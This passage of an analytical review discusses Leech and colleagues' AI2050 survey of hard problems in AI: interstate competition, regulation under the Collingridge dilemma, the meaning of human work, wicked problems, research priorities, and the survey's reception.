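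To put principles into practice, the survey recommends model cards, which describe how developers trained a model and where it performs badly, and legal protection for whistleblowers. It also suggests that AI workers can help, citing the protest by Google employees against military work. Their leverage comes from a shortage of talent, so it may shrink as AI takes over more of their work.

### HP8: competition between states

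Leech and colleagues describe international competition over AI as a winner-take-most contest, in which success makes further success easier. They consider "arms race" inaccurate because only a minority of the capabilities that countries pursue are entirely military, and because AI, unlike weapons, can raise productivity once built. Countries compete for data, hardware, software and talent, and try to deny them to rivals, for example by controlling a step in chip production that few others can perform.

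This difference matters for diplomacy because countries that hold back AI give up new medicines and cheaper goods, whereas two countries that scrap equal numbers of missiles can preserve the balance between them and save money. An arms race can still take place within the wider contest. The survey cites peace researchers in Hamburg who expected AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare to weaken stability, both in arms competition and in a crisis. They expected AI to be stabilising only in intelligence and command.

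The harms are a collective action problem because no country can prevent them alone. Suppose two armies each have an autonomous weapon that sometimes misidentifies targets. Both would be safer if both waited for a better version, but each fears being the only one to wait, so both deploy now. Other harms are hard to blame on any one group. The political scientist Allan Dafoe compares AI to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change.

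Leech and colleagues suggest managing military AI through confidence-building measures, shared norms and eventually treaties, though they found leading states generally uninterested in regulating it. The United States and China have since begun to discuss it. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

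The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The incident channel may be more useful than the promise, since it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither side can easily check whether a person or a program chose the other's targets, so each still fears being the only one to hold back.

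### HP9: regulating before the effects are known

HP9 is about institutions within a country. Its central difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators can't foresee a technology's effects until people use it widely, and by then it is harder to change. Acting early may block useful innovation, but waiting may allow serious harm. Leech and colleagues think AI is an extreme case because it is "a technology which can misuse itself", which makes waiting more dangerous.

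The survey arranges possible responses in five layers:

1. The technical layer covers how different AI systems work.
2. The responsibility layer covers their social, ethical and legal effects.
3. The regulation layer defines what rules must address.
4. The public policy layer contains the laws, standards and codes themselves.
5. The collaborative layer balances the interests of the people and organisations involved.

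Leech and colleagues wrongly credit these five layers to Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida, both in the survey and in the condensed version on Leech's website. Gasser and Almeida's *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017) proposes only three layers: technical, ethical, and social and legal. The five come from a 2020 article by Bernd Wirtz, Jan Weyerer and Benjamin Sturm, which builds partly on the three-layer model and which the survey cites beside its fifth layer. The mistake probably comes from Sigfrids and colleagues, who credit the five layers to both groups in wording that the survey follows closely. They also warn that nobody had tested these models empirically, a caveat the survey omits.

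The survey then names about sixteen instruments, including procurement rules, third-party certification, permits, criminal law, competition law and private regulatory markets. It calls compute governance, which tracks and controls advanced chips, a leading example. It doesn't otherwise rank the instruments by cost, effectiveness or urgency, so a legislator wouldn't learn from it which to pursue first.

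Legislators have since made some of these choices. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the American states, and on The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) for the European Union.

| Law | When it applies | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
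| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, for large developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to the other two states, plus annual independent audits of large developers |
| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | In stages | Ban on apps that make fake nude images from 2 December 2026; duties for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

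The state laws are a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma because they mainly require information. Developers must explain how they manage risks and report what goes wrong, so later rules can draw on better evidence. But a company can publish a poor risk framework, and of the three states only Illinois will require an independent audit. The EU instead set detailed duties early, then postponed those for high-risk systems. It could ban fake nude images sooner because the harm was already clear. None of the four laws requires tracking of advanced chips, the measure the survey singled out.

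### HP10: whether human effort would still matter

If an AI did someone's job better than they could, that person might lose more than an income. The survey's account of this loss comes from the philosopher John Danaher, whose severance problem has four steps:

1. Many people find meaning in making a difference, so that the world would be worse if they had not acted.
2. AI could one day do everything that people do to improve the world, at least as well as they do.
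3. If a machine would have achieved the same result anyway, a person's effort makes no difference.
4. Keeping machines out of some activities solves only part of the problem, because machines could still replace the people who do them.

The last step is the weakest, because it extends a claim about what a machine *would* do to what it *could* do. Suppose a volunteer cooks at a shelter. If a robot would cook whenever she stayed at home, her work doesn't affect whether people eat. If the shelter has no robot, people go hungry without her, so she makes a difference even though a robot could do the same work. She isn't indispensable, but few people ever have been. Hospitals, for example, replace nurses who resign. The worry does apply if the shelter refuses a robot only to give her something to do. Her work would then meet a need that others had preserved for her benefit, and she might reasonably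 find it less meaningful.

Leech and colleagues offer chess as a reason to hope that people can still find meaning when machines outperform them. Computers have beaten the best players for over 25 years, yet human chess has an audience many thousands of times larger than that of machine chess. A racing championship for self-driving cars closed after six seasons for lack of interest and money. People evidently care about human performance even when machines perform better, and the paper suggests that competition between humans may be enough for meaning.

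That reply works for activities that people value for their own sake, such as sport, games and live music, but not for work that they value for its results. A patient with a tumour wants it found, and would have little reason to prefer a less accurate radiologist just because they were human. Even in entertainment, the reply depends on audiences knowing that the performer is human. Leech and colleagues leave open whether people will still prefer human actors in films once they can't tell them from artificial ones.

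Danaher also worries about agency, because people may stop taking part in politics if effort comes to seem unnecessary, and democracies depend on citizens who protest, organise and keep watch on those in power. The popularity of chess does little to ease this worry, because most people who follow it watch rather than play.

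## Whether the problems can be solved, what the paper recommends and how it was received

Leech and colleagues ask whether the ten Hard Problems are "wicked problems", a term from urban planning for social problems that by their nature nobody can solve. They raise the question because one of the ten is to work out what it means to be human, which no test could show people had done, and several others look just as difficult to finish. They answer that realistic and precise versions of the ten are not wicked.

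### What makes a problem wicked

The design theorist Horst Rittel used the term in a Berkeley seminar in 1967. In 1973 he and the planner Melvin Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems:

1. Nobody can state the problem fully without already having a solution in mind.
2. There is no stopping rule, so nothing marks the point at which the work is done.
3. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false.
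4. No immediate or final test shows whether a solution worked.
5. Every attempt has lasting effects, so planners can't learn by trial and error.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions.
7. Each problem is essentially unique.
8. Each problem is a symptom of another one.
9. People can explain the problem in several ways, and their explanation determines what kind of solution they look for.
10. Planners are answerable for the harm that their attempts do.

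The survey contrasts a city's water and sewer pipes with its public transport. Engineers understand pipes well and can easily design a near-optimal network. A transit system involves many more choices, and each has good and bad consequences.

Agreement explains much of the difference. Suppose a city can afford one of two tram lines. The first would save 10,000 commuters 12 minutes a day each, or 120,000 minutes. The second would save 4,000 residents without cars 25 minutes a day each, or 100,000. If every minute counts equally, the first line is better. If the council decides that a minute matters one and a half times as much to someone without a car, the second line's total rises to 150,000, making it the better choice. The arithmetic is simple, but engineers can't use it to work out the right weight.

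### The argument that the Hard Problems are not wicked

The survey's argument has four premises:

1. Wickedness comes in degrees, and making progress requires separating questions of fact from questions of value.
2. A problem that is mostly about facts has near-optimal solutions once people agree on a loss function, a rule that combines several measures into one score.
3. HP1 and HP4 have agreed criteria for success, and people can test the proposed solutions.
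4. Realistic and precise versions of the other problems aren't wicked either.

If all this is right, people might solve some or all of the ten by 2050, or at least get closer.

The case is fairly strong for HP1 and HP4. Researchers can check whether a model does something its predecessors couldn't, and chemists can check whether a predicted molecule works. But people may agree on a result and still disagree about its importance. In their discussion of safety, Leech and colleagues quote Boaz Barak's observation that people have historically underestimated AI's future benchmark scores and overestimated their broader implications.

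More facts don't always bring agreement either. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examines the debates over climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, in which science is central. It concludes that any policy problem can have wicked tendencies, however much scientific information decision-makers have. Similarly, people might agree on what an AI system can do and still disagree about whether its developer should release it.

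Leech and colleagues give much less support for the other eight problems, and only assert that these would become manageable if someone stated them precisely. They concede that HP3 and HP6 to HP9, which directly involve human values, lack both stopping rules and testable solutions. HP10 also has no stopping rule, they concede, and they add only that the history of philosophy gives us a working understanding of the general question. They don't classify HP2 or HP5, and both seem mixed. Engineers can measure how often a self-driving car misses a stop sign, and economists can measure unemployment, but neither figure settles how many misses are acceptable or who should support people who lose their jobs.

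However, a well-defined problem can still lack a general solution, so showing that a problem isn't wicked doesn't show that anyone can solve it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but argues that they generally can't guarantee alignment in open-ended use. One supporting result is that checking an alignment property for every possible input is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, which means that no known method stays practical in the worst case as networks grow. For systems that can run any program, the same check is undecidable, which means that no procedure always gives the right answer. Developers may still be able to verify a particular restricted system.

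Making a problem more precise may also replace it with a different one. The survey defines alignment more precisely as making a system at least try to do what its user intends. As Großmann points out, this intention could be an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. A developer can choose one of these in advance and test for it. But many systems that each pass the test may still cause harm through their effects on one another and on institutions, and preventing that harm was much of the reason for wanting alignment.

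Eric Schmidt, who funds AI2050, has since taken a gloomier view of a related problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, describes safely managing fully automated AI research as a wicked problem, meaning that its requirements are hard to define, every attempted solution changes it, and nobody can fully test safeguards in advance. The three authors distinguish this from controlling a single AI system, where they think researchers have made progress.

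### Whether the label matters

The label "wicked" may be too vague to rely on heavily. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos argue in the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* that Rittel and Webber's list is so ambiguous that it could cover every societal problem or almost none. If a problem needs all ten properties to count as wicked, Leech et al.'s claim is easy to defend but not very informative. Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* and found that the experts considered few policy problems, if any, to have all ten.

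Arrhenius and Roussos also reject the pessimism behind the list. Rittel and Webber thought the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail, yet economists such as Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee have used field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. Such experiments support the survey's optimism better than its own separation of facts from values does. A government could make progress on HP5 by trial and error, for example by subsidising the hiring of beginners in some towns but not others and comparing the results.

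Many scholars now agree with the survey that wickedness comes in degrees. *Position* (2026), which calls for AI to centre on the planet as well as people, advises researchers to ask how wicked their problem is and in what respects. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* argues instead that wicked and tame problems involve different types of difficulty, which arise from how people perceive and respond to a problem.

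A single scale may hide an important difference between the complexity of a system and disagreement among the people involved. *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), summarises a framework by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco that separates the two. Predicting protein structures is complex, but biologists agree on what a correct answer is, so they mainly need better analysis. A school's policy on AI homework is simpler, but teachers and parents may want different things, so they need to negotiate. HP8 and HP9 require both analysis and negotiation. Sharpening a problem can reduce its complexity, but it may only hide the disagreement.

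The strongest defence of the survey's optimism is that partial progress counts. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, argue that "solving" wicked problems is an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard, and that people can instead improve them or manage them better. AI2050 already counts staying ahead of a problem as solving it. But if partial progress is enough, the survey did not need to deny that its problems were wicked, since people can make progress on wicked problems too.

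In *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), Turnbull and Hoppe describe how officials do this by dividing a problem into smaller questions, closing some and opening others, until partial answers are enough to act on. Sharpening a problem closes questions, and it is hard to know which ones to reopen.

### A precise version of HP9

To solve HP9, institutions must keep up with AI and use it to benefit society. A testable version might be that, during 2029, large AI developers report at least 90% of serious safety incidents to a regulator within 72 hours of discovering them. This is realistic, since New York's new law sets the same deadline for critical incidents. Auditors could check the reporting rate by comparing the incidents in developers' internal records with the regulator's files.

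That would be a real achievement, because regulators can't respond to an accident they haven't heard about. But the question doesn't cover whether they respond well, or how universities and publishers adapt. Someone also has to define a serious incident, including whether a wrongly refused welfare claim counts. Developers could also game the measure by keeping poor records. If they left another 20 incidents out of both their records and their reports, the true rate would be 37 out of 60, or 62%, but the auditors would still calculate 92.5%.

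More fundamentally, the precise question avoids the conflict over values in HP9 by leaving out what the reports are for. Leech and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of democracy and supporters of a ruling elite protected by AI surveillance would see very different breakthroughs as progress. An authoritarian government could easily meet the 72-hour target and then use the reports to suppress embarrassing news.

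Officials could add questions about other institutions and replace any that stopped being useful. They would still have to judge whether the questions together captured what mattered about HP9, and there is no rule for deciding when that judgement is final. Sharpening a Hard Problem can therefore produce parts that people can finish, but choosing those parts remains open-ended.

### Where extra effort should go

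Leech and colleagues describe HP1 and HP4 as the most intensely researched and best-resourced of the ten problems, and call them "the accelerator". They argue that extra effort on capabilities may achieve less than effort elsewhere, because an entire industry already works on them. Faster capabilities progress also leaves society less time to improve human oversight, stabilise international relations and build social safety nets. They want work on all the problems to begin now.

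Crowding is the weaker of these reasons, because the value of extra effort also depends on whether it can succeed. According to the survey, HP1 and HP4 have the clearest tests, so its advice would move people to work where success is harder to recognise. The advice may still be right, but a funder would need some evidence that more effort on the neglected problems would lead to progress.

The argument from time is stronger. Suppose a country needs ten years to build an adequate safety net, and faster AI development cuts the time available from fifteen years to eight. Extra capabilities research then does harm even if it succeeds, and perhaps because it succeeds. The argument applies much less to HP4, since a better battery or a new drug doesn't usually bring more powerful AI closer.

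The advice is too general to guide spending. Leech and colleagues address "AI researchers, funding agencies, and society at large", but don't assign tasks to particular organisations. They also don't rank the eight problems outside the accelerator, suggest budgets or set milestones before 2050. A foundation with $10 million couldn't use the survey to choose between research on verifying neural networks and a series of citizens' assemblies. Literature reviews rarely include budgets, but this one reviewed the priorities of a programme with $125 million to spend, so even a rough ranking would have been useful.

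### Two other sets of priorities

Two months after the survey appeared, a founder and several leaders of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-running Stanford project, published ten priorities of their own in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). The table matches these priorities with the nearest Hard Problems.

| Priority | Nearest Hard Problem |
|---|---|
| Scientific foundations | HP1 |
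| Safety, reliability and equity | HP2 and HP7 |
| Regulation | HP9 |
| Disinformation | HP7 |
| Resources for academic researchers | HP6 |
| Keeping talent in universities | HP6 |
| Jobs and the economy | HP5 |
| Diplomacy | HP8 |
| Long-term psychological, social and cultural effects | HP10 |
| Catastrophic outcomes | HP3 and HP8 |

The two lists overlap considerably, which suggests that the AI2050 list isn't eccentric. They differ more in how they divide the problems. Horvitz and colleagues devote two priorities to universities and none to beneficial uses of AI. They also make disinformation a separate priority, whereas the survey discusses it as one harm among several. Some of their proposals are more definite than the survey's, such as laws against deploying powerful systems that fail to meet standards of due diligence. But they admit that their recommendations are "high-level and broad",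 and like the survey, they don't provide a ranking or a budget.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) differs more in its timing. Forethought, a research organisation, expects AI that can replace human researchers to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's cognitive work grows about 25-fold. If AI's work kept growing at that rate after roughly matching human effort, total research effort would rise very quickly. At ten times the usual pace, the 26 years of progress between the survey's publication and 2050 would take about two years and seven months.

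Human decisions wouldn't speed up to match. Forethought compares this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some of the resulting challenges, including destructive weapons and the concentration of power, resemble those in the survey. Others go beyond it, such as claims to resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Leech and colleagues deliberately leave out the moral status of AI systems.

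The forecast depends on trends continuing, and the evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research is mixed. But Forethought also offers a way to set priorities that would be useful even if the forecast is wrong. Aligned AI may eventually help with some challenges, so those can wait. People should start with challenges that will arrive before that help does, and with solutions that will soon become impossible. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will lead, but the eventual leader would have little reason to agree afterwards. By this test, parts of HP8 and HP9 are more urgent than most of HP10. The survey doesn't show this difference because it uses a single date, 2050.

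### Review status and comment

There is little evidence about the paper's reception. In July 2026, Leech's CV listed it as in review at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, more than two years after it appeared online. The CV also lists two papers from 2026, so the entry is less likely to be out of date.

A week after the paper came out, Stephen Arnold, a blogger who once worked for a large consulting firm, praised the authors in ArnoldIT's *AI* (2024) for tackling a difficult subject. He thought college students writing about AI's social effects would find the paper useful, but he was more doubtful about looking 25 years ahead. He recalled his boss at the consulting firm telling him, "We don't do science fiction." The firm usually kept its forecasts to between six and twelve months.

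Arnold's objection is partly misdirected because he rewrote the ten headings, which describe success, as predictions, for example that people will use AI responsibly by 2050. He also doubted that an optimist could claim to have any of the ten challenges covered, and that criticism doesn't depend on how he read the headings. Neither his post nor the CV shows how much other researchers have used the survey.
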